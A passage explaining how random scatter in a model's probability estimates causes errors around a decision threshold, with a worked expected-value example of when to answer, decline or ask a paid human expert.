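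Scatter, or random variation in the probabilities, pushes some right answers below the threshold and some wrong ones above it, especially when many probabilities are close to the threshold. Averaging repeated estimates reduces both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other.

Asking for help is a third option, besides answering and declining. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a mistake loses 4, declining is worth 0, and a human expert who is always right charges 0.5. Asking the expert is then worth 0.5, which is better than declining. Answering alone is worth p − 4(1 − p), which exceeds 0.5 only when p is above 90%, so the model should answer above that threshold and otherwise ask. If the expert charged 1.2, asking would lose 0.2, so the model should decline rather than ask, and the threshold for answering would return to 80%. A model that always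 gives the same probability would ask about every question or none under this rule, so it can't divide the work with the expert.
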